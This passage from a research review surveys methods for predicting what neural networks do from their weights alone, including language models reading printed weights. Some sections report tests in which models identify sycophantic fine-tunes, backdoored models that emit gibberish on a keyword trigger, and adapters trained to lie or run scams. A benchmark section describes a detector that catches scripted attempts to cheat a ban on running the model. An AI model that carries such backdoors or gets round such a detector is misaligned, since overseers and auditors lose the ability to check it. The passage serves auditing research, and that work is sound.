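A trained reader runs quickly. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, studied adapters, which are small sets of added weights that specialise a base model. Their readers took at most a few seconds per adapter, even for adapters sized for a base model with 175 billion weights. Most of the computation comes earlier, because someone has to train the model population and, if the property is a capability, run every model in it to find the right answers. A reader therefore saves effort only when many more models of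 the same kind need to be assessed. It also can't learn to predict a capability that hardly varies among its examples.

### Readers that ignore the order of units

Han and colleagues describe in their survey how early readers worked directly on the raw weights and later ones took symmetry into account. An ordinary network treats the first number in its input as meaning the same thing every time. Because of permutation symmetry, lists of weights don't behave like that. A large layer has far too many orderings for a reader to learn from examples that they are all equivalent, so the design has to guarantee it. If G is the set of reorderings that leave a network's function unchanged, the reader r must satisfy the invariance condition

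r(gθ) = r(θ) for every g in G.

Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, write out what a reordering does to a layer with weight matrix W and biases b:

W → P_J W P_Iᵀ and b → P_J b.

Here P_J reorders the layer's own units and P_I reorders the units of the layer before it. The next layer must apply P_J to its inputs so that its weights still match the reordered units.

An invariant reader can still use the positions of weights. For example, it can multiply each hidden unit's bias by its output weight and add the results. In the nine-weight network, unit A gives 0 × 1 = 0 and unit B gives −1 × −2 = 2, so the total is 2. Listing B before A doesn't change the total, but swapping only the output weights, which broke the network, changes it to −1. The total therefore distinguishes the working network from the broken one.

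*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* introduced layers that let a reader learn such quantities for simple layered networks, and Zhou and colleagues did the same in 2023 for both these and convolutional networks. In simplified form, each layer of these weights-only readers replaces every weight with a new number computed from the weight itself, the average of its row and the average of its column. The layer uses one learned formula for all the weights. Because the formula treats all units alike, reordering the units only reorders the new numbers. This property, F(gθ) = gF(θ), is called equivariance. After several such layers, the reader averages the resulting numbers, so its output doesn't depend on the order of the units.

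### Reading the wiring

Equivariant layers of this kind need someone to specify the symmetries of each architecture. Graph readers instead treat the network as a graph, in which each unit is a node and each weight is a number on the connection between two nodes. In each round, the reader updates every node using its neighbours' values and the weights connecting them. After the last round, it pools the nodes into one prediction. The nodes have no order, so reordering the units doesn't change the prediction, and the same reader can take networks of different shapes. Graph readers are also weights-only, since they never run an input through the network under study.

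Kozyra and Bronstein compared published scores for both kinds of reader on two older tests. In one, each network stores a single image by turning pixel coordinates into brightness, and the reader names the digit in the image. The equivariant reader from *Equivariant Architectures* got 85.7% right, and the best graph reader got 97.3%. In the other, the reader ranks small CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy. All the listed scores fell between 0.92 and 0.94 on Kendall's tau, and the simpler predictors of Unterthiner and colleagues had already come close to that on their own collections of networks. The collections may not match exactly, but it seems that following a network's wiring helps a great deal in identifying the image it stores and adds little in predicting a small classifier's accuracy.

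The first of these properties is a label for the image the network encodes, and anyone could find the label by running the network once per pixel and looking at the result. The second is the network's accuracy on one test set.

### One reader for many architectures

Graph readers need much more computation as networks grow. A transformer with 85 million weights has about 84,000 nodes, so comparing every node with every other means about 7 billion pairs. Kozyra and Bronstein reduce the number of pairs by treating positions that have to be reordered together as one object, which they call an interface. Units A and B in the nine-weight network form one interface. In a typical transformer, every layer adds its result to the same running total, so the entries of that total form a single interface from the first layer to the last. Each attention head has two more interfaces, and each block's feed-forward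 layer has one. A transformer with L blocks of h heads therefore has 1 + L(2h + 1) interfaces. With 12 blocks of 12 heads, that is 301 interfaces, or about 90,000 pairs.

Their software traces a model's code as it runs on example inputs to work out which weights have to move together, without using the weights' values. Automating this helps because it is easy to get wrong by hand. An earlier graph design by Kofinas and colleagues treated some reorderings across attention heads as harmless, although they change what the network does. The reader then alternates between updating each weight's features from its row and column and passing information between short summaries of all the interfaces. Removing the second step lowered a small version's tau from 0.71 to 0.33.

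To test the reader, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes. They used 100 transformer architectures with 0.11 to 9.1 million weights, and trained 12 networks of each, one for every combination of four amounts of training data and three learning rates. The reader had to predict each network's error on 20 groups of classes in clean, blurred and noisy pictures, which made 60 numbers per network. These errors measure some of the most specific abilities that anyone in this literature has tried to predict, and the abilities count as capabilities in the sense of performance over a domain.

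The reader was trained on 43 architectures. On seven unseen architectures of similar size, it ranked the 12 networks of each architecture with an average tau of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier reader. On eight unseen architectures larger than any in training, the averages were 0.75 and 0.58. Compared with guessing the training average, the reader reduced squared error over the 60 targets by 77% on the similar-sized architectures and by 67% on the larger ones.

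It is less clear what the reader detected in the weights. Twelve networks make 66 pairs, and 54 of those pairs differ in the amount of training data. If more data always lowered the error, ranking the networks by amount of data alone would order those 54 pairs correctly and give a tau of about 0.82. The main comparison doesn't include this baseline. The ranking also uses each network's average error, so it doesn't show whether the reader can detect how networks differ on a particular group of classes. The squared error does cover the 60 targets separately, but a network that is worse overall is probably worse on most of them. Kozyra and Bronstein trained each reader once, so the effect of chance is unknown. They also showed that their own reader can process GPT-2 models with up to 355 million weights, but they tested only memory use and didn't predict anything about trained models of that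 size.

### Learning without labels

Labelled populations take a lot of work to produce, but public repositories contain many unlabelled models. Self-supervised learning trains a reader on a task that needs no labels, such as compressing a model's weights into a short list of numbers and rebuilding the weights from it. A simple predictor can then use this short list, called an embedding, and should need fewer labelled examples.

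Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth introduced embeddings of this kind for model populations in 2021. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), Schürholt and colleagues later drew new weights from the embedding space and found that the resulting networks performed well as starting points for training and in combination. This is fairly good evidence that the embeddings keep some of what makes a network work. *Adapters as Data* builds a similar embedding for adapters from weights alone, and aims to use it to edit adapters and produce varied new ones.

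These readers take only a model's weights as input and produce an embedding. Estimating a capability from that embedding still requires measuring the capability on some of the models. Some later versions cut the weights into windows so they can take larger models, but Kozyra and Bronstein point out that these versions don't guarantee invariance.

### Artificial inputs and single layers

Kahana and colleagues' method, ProbeGen, avoids the symmetry problem by running the model on learned artificial inputs. It is therefore not a weights-only method, and its success is not evidence that weights can be read without a forward pass.

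ProbeX, the weights-only method of Horwitz and colleagues, multiplies a weight matrix W by a matrix U, whose columns are learned probes, and gives the product WU to the reading network. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and 128 probes, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to about 524,000. ProbeX works within a Model Tree, their term for a base model and the models fine-tuned (trained further) from it. Models in one tree start with their hidden units in the same order and mostly keep it, so reordering is much less of a problem than among networks trained from scratch. Over 70% of the Hugging Face models that name their base model belong to trees with at least 100 members.

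Different matrices can give the same product when there are fewer probes than columns. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1 with the single probe (1, 1). MVProbe, a 2026 method by Heo, Seo and Yoo, therefore adds products of probes with Wᵀ, WWᵀ and WᵀW. WWᵀ describes how pairs of rows relate, and WᵀW does the same for columns.

### Measuring from the base model

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. If a weight is 10.00 in the base model and becomes 10.02 in one descendant and 9.99 in another, nearly all of each number comes from the base. Shin and colleagues subtract the base first, so that the reader receives +0.02 and −0.01. They call this difference the displacement,

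Δ = W − W_pre,

where W_pre is the same layer in the base model. They apply MVProbe's four kinds of product to displacements, using the change in WᵀW and WWᵀ for the last two. There is a reason to expect those changes to be informative. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, WᵀW changes by approximately

−2η Sym(∇_H L · Hᵀ),

where H is the layer's input, ∇_H L is how the training error changes as that input changes, and Sym averages a matrix with its transpose. The total change therefore records, roughly, which input features mattered for reducing the error.

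Shin and colleagues used four families of image classifiers, including three transformer families with 2,988 models in total. Each classifier had been fine-tuned on a random 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and the weight-reading network had to predict which ones. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reader | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
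| ProbeX | 89.9% | 89.2% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| MVProbe | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Displacement from the base | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| Displacement from a learned reference | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

The first row uses the same kind of statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues used to predict the accuracy of small networks well. On the transformers, these statistics did little or no better than guessing. Simple statistics can evidently show how well a network has trained but reveal almost nothing about what it trained on.

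Subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size as the base made little difference, so the choice of what to subtract matters. A reader could in principle learn the subtraction for itself, but when Shin and colleagues gave MVProbe an adjustable offset that started at zero, its score on ResNet rose only from 91.09% to 91.11%. The base model turned out to be unnecessary. In the last row of the table, the reference starts as the average of the family's training models and then changes during training, which helps when the base is unknown. This requires the analyst to group the models by family. Shin and colleagues recovered the three transformer families perfectly from the weights alone, but accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when they replaced 5% of a family's training models with models from outside it.

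The predicted property is a label that records which classes were in the training data. A classifier trained on pictures of maple trees can probably recognise them, so the label may stand in for a rough capability. But Shin and colleagues checked the predictions against the training lists, not against how well each model recognised each class. Two models trained on maples would get the same label even if one recognised 60% of maples and the other 90%.

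Their other experiment, on adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, also concerns training data. Each adapter had trained on pictures of one class out of 1,000. For adapters from 150 classes it had not trained on, the reader matched the weights to numerical descriptions of the class names and chose the right class out of the 150 in 98.5% of cases.

### Accuracy and training data from adapters

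LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, leaves a layer's base matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + UVᵀ. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, U and V might have eight columns each, a number called the rank. The adapter then has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adapters suit weight-space learning because they are small and plentiful, and each is already a change to a known base model.

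They have a different symmetry from ordinary networks. Doubling U and halving V leaves the product unchanged, and so does any invertible mixing of U's columns that V undoes. A reader f should therefore satisfy

f(UR, V(R⁻¹)ᵀ) = f(U, V) for every invertible matrix R.

Infinitely many such R exist. Putterman and colleagues compared several ways of handling them. One reader receives U and V as they are and so fails the condition. Another receives only the singular values of UVᵀ, which measure how strongly the adapter changes the layer in its main directions but not what those directions are. A third receives the full product. Their own design, GL-net, first shrinks U and V with learned matrices and then multiplies them, which satisfies the condition with much less computation than the full product requires.

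They trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, on science exam questions from a collection called ARC. Each adapter had random training settings and a random selection from 19 question sources. The readers had to predict each adapter's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the collection, and identify which sources it had been trained on.

| The reader receives | ARC-Challenge accuracy (R²) | Which sources (share correct) |
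|---|---|---|
| U and V as stored | 0.107 | 51.6% |
| Singular values only | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| Full product UVᵀ | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| U and V, through GL-net | 0.987 | 60.5% |

The R² of 0.987 for predicting a language model's score on a recognised test is weaker evidence that capability can be read from weights than it first appears, because singular values alone do nearly as well, as the second row shows. Putterman and colleagues note that singular values stay the same if every entry of U changes sign, which can ruin the adapter. A network that reads only singular values would miss that change, so it can hardly be detecting knowledge of science. Most likely it measures how strongly each adapter was trained, which was enough to predict accuracy in a population where training settings varied at random.

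Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained 2,046 Stable Diffusion adapters with identical settings on different selections from ten classes of pictures. A reader given singular values predicted the number of classes correctly for 73.1% of adapters, but correctly judged whether a given class was present only 65.6% of the time. GL-net scored 46.8% on the number of classes and 90.4% on the presence of each class. So the directions contain information about what an adapter has learned, while singular values mainly reflect how much it has learned from. For the language model, the readers that received the directions were hardly better at predicting accuracy and still struggled to identify the sources.

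A third population consisted of 3,900 Stable Diffusion adapters, each trained on photographs of one celebrity. GL-net predicted how well each model's pictures matched their prompts, with an R² of 0.884. Prompt matching is a measure of general quality, and measuring it directly takes 660 forward passes per model. GL-net also predicted five attributes of the celebrity, such as facial hair, with 91.3% accuracy, but these attributes are labels for the training data.

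Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, repeated the test of accuracy prediction with a larger population. They trained 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy, the easier science questions, and held back a tenth of them for testing. Their reader first rewrites each update as

UVᵀ = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ,

where each σₖ is a singular value and uₖ and vₖ are the output and input directions that go with it. This form depends only on the product, apart from details such as signs, which a fixed rule settles. The reader then processes the components with a transformer. Its predictions of accuracy were off by 0.32 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true values was 0.99. A simple network given the raw U and V was off by 1.29 points, with a correlation of 0.72.

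This is probably the most precise weights-only prediction of a language model's test score so far. But all 10,000 adapters trained on the same questions and differed only in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Unterthiner and colleagues could predict accuracy with an R² above 0.9 from training settings alone, and the W2T results don't include that comparison. A few adapters also probably scored very differently from the rest, since the simple network's average error was 1.29 points but its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more influence, was 3.31. Recognising those adapters would account for much of the correlation. The test score is a real measure of performance, but the experiment doesn't show that the weight-reading network could separate two equally well-trained adapters with different skills.

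W2T performed much worse on labels for language data. Its AUROC was 0.61 for identifying the emotions in the training texts of 20,000 Llama adapters, each trained on one short text, compared with 0.90 for identifying the attributes of celebrities from Stable Diffusion adapters. The low score may be due more to the adapters than to W2T, because one short text gives an adapter very little to learn from.

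The last experiment with W2T comes closest to identifying what an adapter is for. Han and colleagues took the reader trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy and, without further training, used its embeddings to search 1,296 adapters for ones trained on the same task as a given adapter. The tasks were ARC-Challenge, yes-or-no reading questions, grade-school maths and short Python programs. Each search was scored on its top ten results, with more credit for matches nearer the top. Each task supplied about a quarter of the adapters, so a random order would score about 25%. The embeddings scored 99% on ARC-Challenge, 88% on Python and 51% on reading, but their 25% on maths was no better than a random order. The task is again only a label and doesn't measure ability, since an adapter can be trained on maths problems and remain bad at maths. Han and colleagues advise against treating predictions from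 such tools as definitive judgments about a model's capability, intent or safety.

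## The view that language models can read weights directly

Each reader in the last section answers one fixed question, and only after someone has built a collection of labelled models. A general language model needs no such collection. An analyst can paste a network's weights into a prompt, ask in plain English what the network does, and get an answer with reasons that the analyst can check against the weights. Supporters expect this to work because large language models have already learned a great deal about neural networks, including the usual starting weights, the common benchmarks and the methods researchers use to analyse networks' internal workings.

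The claim comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by the MIT researchers Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab. It appeared on 2 November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra named the right game for all four small game-playing networks they tested, without a list of candidates. It also worked out whether each of three small image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, though it mistook the filled shapes for outlines. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones. Their tests of Astra include the four failures with the sycophantic Gemma model described earlier.

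In the experiments on games and image generators, Astra had only the weights as printed numbers. According to a critique by Matthew Honnibal, cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), it could analyse the weights with Python in every language-model experiment, including the failed attempts on Gemma. Both setups count as weights-only here, as long as the Python code doesn't run the model.

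### Naming a game from its input layer

The prompts list the weights by input, with one line for each unit that feeds into a layer. In this format, the nine-weight network becomes "1, 1" for the first input, "1, 1" for the second, "0, −1" for the hidden biases, then "1", "−2" and "0" for the output. The game-playing networks have about 17,000 weights. Each takes as input a board of 10 by 10 squares, split into separate grids for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt identifies each grid for the language model.

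Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the test on the same four networks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than guessing. Shuffling doesn't change simple statistics such as the average, so the models must have used the positions of the weights. The researchers credit this control to the original study, though *Same Fix, Different Weights* lists no controls for that study.

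Most of the information turns out to lie in the first layer. In one training step, the weight from input i to hidden unit j changes in proportion to

xᵢ δⱼ,

where xᵢ is the value of the input and δⱼ measures how much the training objective depends on that unit. If a square never contains a moving object, its input in that grid is always zero, and its weights keep their small starting values. The weights leaving each square therefore map where things appeared during training. Breakout's paddle shows up as a row along the bottom, Pong's as a column, and Pac-Man's corridors as a maze. Goworek and colleagues credit the software engineer Sean Goedecke with showing that a few lines of code turn the first layer into a picture that a person can recognise.

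To test whether Astra could read more than this map, they trained networks on three games of their own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network with much less training had used only six holes, and Astra found those same six, which is good evidence that it was reading the weights and not guessing from the name. But it wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the asteroid's route almost perfectly, but missed that the ship fired the bullets and called the game Frogger. On a shooting game, it did better in one of three runs, when it inferred that a player who never leaves the middle row must use "up" and "down" for something other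 than moving, and suggested firing.

Like the training labels in the last section, the right answers to these questions don't depend on how well a network performs.

Another experiment by Goworek and colleagues did recover performance. They gave Astra and Opus 5.5 a Breakout network and asked each to translate it into an ordinary Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code, but the instructions forbade running the network or simulating the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, and averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, exactly as the network did. The models also translated weaker Breakout networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and reproduced their flaws. A person can read such a program to learn what the network can and can't do. The first network, for instance, ignores the bricks and moves the paddle to where the ball will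 land.

However, language models had written all these networks by hand, as rules converted into weights. The best one, written by Astra, had only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, and its units mostly acted as on/off switches. Ordinary training makes nearly all the weights nonzero and spreads each computation over many units. The experiment shows that a language model can recover a program that someone wrote into a network, which is much easier than working out what a network has learned through training.

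The ability seems to be recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway", for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. Among models with public weights, Kimi-K3.1-Pro named 11 of 12. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B named 50 of 132, compared with 17 of 116 after shuffling.

### Games without a map

Subham Kundu's replication, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, removed the spatial layout from the networks' inputs. He trained networks to play four Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, with the same 18 possible actions in every game. Each network had 13,586 weights. Opus 5.5 received the printed weights, with no tools and no list of games, and named the correct game in 14 of 20 attempts (70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%). Guessing among the four games would be right 25% of the time.

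Opus got Pong and Freeway right in all five attempts, Breakout in four, and Ms. Pac-Man in none. Its explanations show that, for Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with unusually large weights, which Kundu confirmed by calculation, and matched them to published maps of what each byte stores. It remembered, for example, that byte 99 in Breakout holds the ball's horizontal position. It recognised Freeway from the large positive biases on the upward actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no map that fitted them. So Opus used the weights to find which inputs matter, but relied on memory for what they mean.

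Opus also recognised all ten untrained networks that Kundu mixed into the experiments. Standard software draws starting weights from a known range and often sets biases to zero, so anyone who knows the convention can easily spot an untrained network. Recognising one is still a correct estimate of capability, since an untrained network can do nothing useful. Unterthiner and colleagues used simple statistics to pick out failed networks in much the same way.

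Relying on memory hurt Opus more in a test with four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Kundu padded the networks to a common shape so that the number of inputs and outputs would not reveal the task. He accidentally chose the shape of the landing task, and Opus gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts, with equal confidence whether it was right or wrong. He then chose another shape, which happened to match a different benchmark, and Opus named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in all 7 attempts where its answer mentioned that some inputs might be unused, and wrong in the other 21.

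Some of the correct answers involved inference. In one network, a single input had weights as large as 17 in magnitude, while no other input's weights exceeded 0.8. An input needs weights that large only if its values are tiny, and Opus correctly concluded that this one must be the speed of a car in a standard hill-climbing task, which never exceeds 0.07.

Opus also favoured familiar answers on other tasks. When the networks generated images of simple shapes, it described handwritten digits in 11 of 21 attempts, including all seven for the network that drew circles. For three small language models trained on Python, romanised Japanese and English, it answered "English" all 15 times. Opus found that the Python model appeared to use 75 to 100 different characters and the others 26 to 38, which could have distinguished the Python model, but it took every count as a sign of English. Astra had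 done much better on a similar task, though with different networks.

Opus did much better at finding copying heads in the same three models. A copying head is a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Kundu identified one in each model by running the model on repeated random characters. Opus could not run the models, so it used Python to multiply weight matrices together. It included the right head in all 15 attempts, though it often named a few extra ones. This is the closest the replication came to reading a capability. Under the definition based on internal computation, a model with a working copying head has the ability to continue a repeated sequence, whatever language it trained on.

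### Frogs in a satellite photograph

If language models fill gaps with familiar answers, a correct answer about a famous dataset is weak evidence that they can read weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried to distinguish reading the weights from guessing a familiar answer. He trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave Opus 5.5 every weight as text, rounded to three decimals, without tools or class names. In the first tests, he asked which dataset the network had been trained on.

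For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, Opus gave the right answer with about 90% confidence. It had found a real pattern in the output layer, where the signs of the weights separated classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the standard order of CIFAR-10, those four classes are vehicles and the other six are animals.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles became classes 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't affect how well the network worked. Opus found the new grouping correctly, but claimed that it matched the standard order and was wrong about all nine class pairs it interpreted. It described the outputs for automobiles, ships and trucks as four-legged animals. Somebody who had followed the network's computation from wheels and hulls to outputs would not have needed the order of the labels. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each array, which reduced accuracy to 7.8%, Opus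 still guessed CIFAR-10. Its confidence dropped to 45%, but it didn't report a problem with the weights.

Opus made the same kind of mistake with less familiar datasets. It took Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10. Given a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate, Opus described the images as photographs of animals, with 70% confidence. It had correctly found a feature that responded to green and favoured output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant "trees".

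Opus was much better at small calculations. Some layers of these networks keep a running variance, which starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest measured value at each training step. If the measured values are small, the running variance is about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps. Opus found variances near 0.729 in networks stopped after three steps and correctly inferred the number of steps.

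It also worked out that the Japanese characters were probably not in colour. The prompt described red, green and blue inputs, but in a grey image these are identical, so training changes their weights by the same amount, and any difference between those weights must date from before training. The software draws each starting weight from between −1/√27 and 1/√27, where 27 is the number of inputs to a filter, so two starting weights can differ by at most 2/√27, or 0.385. None of the differences exceeded this limit. The argument was not conclusive, because two of the networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit.

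Ahmed concludes that Opus combined accurate arithmetic at the edges of the network with remembered facts about popular datasets. He found no evidence that it followed the computation in between. By its own account, Opus often examined only a few units in the middle layers, though tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply would be difficult for anyone. Ahmed ran most tests only once and did not test Astra. He also did not ask Opus to calculate a network's output for a given input, which would have directly tested whether it could follow the computation. Still, his results make it hard to accept that a language model has understood a network just because it names a famous dataset.

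### Finding the bad model in a pair

An auditor is more likely to ask whether a language model has a dangerous or dishonest tendency than which game a network plays. Astra's four failures with the sycophantic Gemma suggested that the method might not detect such tendencies. Kundu, however, fine-tuned three pairs of the same small Gemma model on the same questions, each with a user's tentative suggestion attached. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to agree with the user. Opus, using Python but no forward passes, picked the sycophantic model in all six runs.

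Opus calculated how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3" from its input to its output. Late heads in one model copied labels much more strongly, and Opus reasoned that a model that repeats the user's choice would need to do that. The calculation required the table that connects words to numbers inside the model, which Kundu supplied. He couldn't establish whether Astra had the same table, so the two language models may not have been doing the same task.

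The score of six out of six is less impressive than it seems, because there were only three pairs and both runs on a pair used the same evidence. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Half the training questions used labels of this kind, which probably made the difference unusually easy to see. The honest models also did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so Opus was distinguishing models that copied the user from models that didn't, which may be easier than distinguishing flattery from good judgment. Even so, the result removes most of the reason to think that sycophancy is especially hard to read from weights.

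Goworek and colleagues trained small language models of 190 million weights and taught some of them to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, which could open the weight files as text but could not run any code, had to identify which of two models had this planted behaviour. It was right in all 10 runs when the behaviour had been taught throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it by further training at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time.

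Astra's successes relied on a side effect of training. Certain rare tokens had clearly changed during training in the poisoned model but still had their starting values in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra could therefore identify the poisoned model, but it was wrong about what the model would do.

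In another test, the researchers trained four adapters, two with harmless personalities and two that made a model lie or run scams. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, though the attempts reused the same four adapters. When the malicious adapter had a hidden trigger, Astra did no better than chance. It did not identify a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these experiments.

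In all of these tests, the language model is told that one of two models is bad. An auditor usually has only one model, isn't told whether it is bad, and would want to know what it does and how often.

### A benchmark that bans running the model

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compares language models on 42 tasks. Ten are reading tasks, such as identifying what a small network was trained to do, finding copying heads, or using the change in a model's weights to work out what concept it learned. On these ten, the language models may use Python but may not run forward passes.

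The ban is hard to enforce. A simple limit on computation doesn't work, because legitimate analysis of a large matrix often takes more computation than a forward pass. Marasini and colleagues instead use software that tracks the arithmetic and looks for the pattern of a forward pass, which is two multiplications by weight matrices with an activation function in between. In a trial of 29 scripted ways to cheat, it flagged 28, and the surrounding security measures blocked the other. The software raised no false alarms in 30 honest cases.

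| Language model | Reading weights | Telling blocked from missing abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.492 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 0.181 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and for reading tasks they essentially measure accuracy. Any run that the software flags scores zero until a person reviews it. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs, so Marasini and colleagues describe all the scores as lower bounds. Each model attempted each task only once or twice.

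The last column is more relevant to capability than the first. A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because something prevents it from using the ability. Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, failed many maths problems because it got stuck repeating itself. When Astra edited the weights to prevent this, the model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Five tasks in *WeightBench* require a language model to attempt a repair if the model it is examining has a blocked ability, and to refuse if that model never had the ability. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each task, about the same as guessing. The other two scored lower, but flagged and unfinished runs count as zero, so this doesn't show that they were worse than guessing.

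The language models that scored 0.744 and 0.928 on reading can evidently extract a good deal from weights, but they could not tell whether an ability was present. Perhaps no one can tell from the weights alone with reasonable effort. Marasini and colleagues used reference solutions to check that the 42 tasks were possible, and half of those solutions relied on access that the language models didn't have, for example by fitting a repair to sample prompts.

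### Training a model to describe its own changes

The language models discussed so far had no special training in reading weights, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Avichal Goel, Yoon Kim, Nir Shavit and Tony Wang, introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that trains a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it.

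The researchers begin by fine-tuning many copies of a base model in known ways, and pair each change with a description in words. They then train a single adapter that works with all the copies. If θ stands for the base weights, Δᵢ for the change in copy i and yᵢ for its description, training looks for the adapter φ that makes

Σ log p(yᵢ | question; θ + Δᵢ + φ)

as large as possible. In words, each copy should give its own description when someone adds the adapter and asks what has changed. An analyst can then add the same adapter to a new copy whose training is unknown and ask the same question.

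The changed weights are part of the model that produces the answer, so they influence it without appearing in the prompt. But the changed model has to run, so the method isn't weights-only in the sense used here. It also works only for descendants of the base model on which the adapter was trained and, like the readers in the last section, needs a population of labelled changes. Ahmed sees no conflict between his results and either this method or Weight Oracles, which fine-tunes language models to read raw weights, because both methods involve training for the task.

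### The cost of printing a billion weights

Language models have only read tiny networks as text, because writing out the weights takes many tokens. Kundu's network of 13,586 weights took about 62,900 tokens at three decimal places, or 4.6 per weight. Writing the weights as whole numbers of thousandths reduced this to 2.6. Coarser rounding saved almost no tokens.

At these rates, printing a model with one billion weights takes between 2.6 and 4.6 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens, so reading the model once would cost between $10,400 and $18,400. A prompt of a million tokens holds between 217,000 and 385,000 weights, so the analyst would need 2,600 to 4,600 prompts and some way of combining the answers. By comparison, 500 test questions of 1,000 tokens each come to half a million tokens, and the small model processes them instead of Opus 5.5.

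More weights also make a network harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

A language model reading weight files can save money by looking at only a small part of them. In the poisoning experiment by Goworek and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B used about 10 million input tokens in its longest runs. If its token counts resemble those for Opus, those tokens would cover at most about 1% of the 380 million weights in the two models. It still identified the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of 28 completed runs, because the evidence lay in a few conspicuous places. Such a partial search would easily miss an ability that leaves no such trace.

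Using tools avoids almost all of the cost of printing the weights. With Python, the weights stay in the computer's memory, and only the results of calculations enter the prompt. Each of Kundu's pairs of Gemma models had about 200 million trainable weights in total, which would have cost roughly $2,100 to $3,700 to print. His runs on these pairs averaged 43 cents each.

But a language model with Python selects which matrices to multiply and which results to look at, and most of the weights never pass through it, so it is no longer reading them directly. Human researchers studying how transformers work developed the calculations that found the copying heads and the sycophantic Gemma. Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably came from training on people's earlier experiments of this type. Neel Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, likewise described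 the original results as Astra being surprisingly good at old-fashioned research into the mechanisms of networks.

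## The view that understanding the mechanism yields estimates or proofs

A predictor that has only learned which weights tend to go with high scores may fail on a network unlike the ones it learned from. Some researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, therefore think correlation is the wrong goal. They want to work out the algorithm that the weights implement, because someone who knows the algorithm can deduce how well it performs, even on untested inputs.

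The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026 about a collection of tiny networks, includes an example with ten weights that its researchers set by hand. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to pick the position of the smaller one. It keeps two hidden values, which after the first number are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second number they become

ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀)) and ReLU(−x₁ + ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀)).

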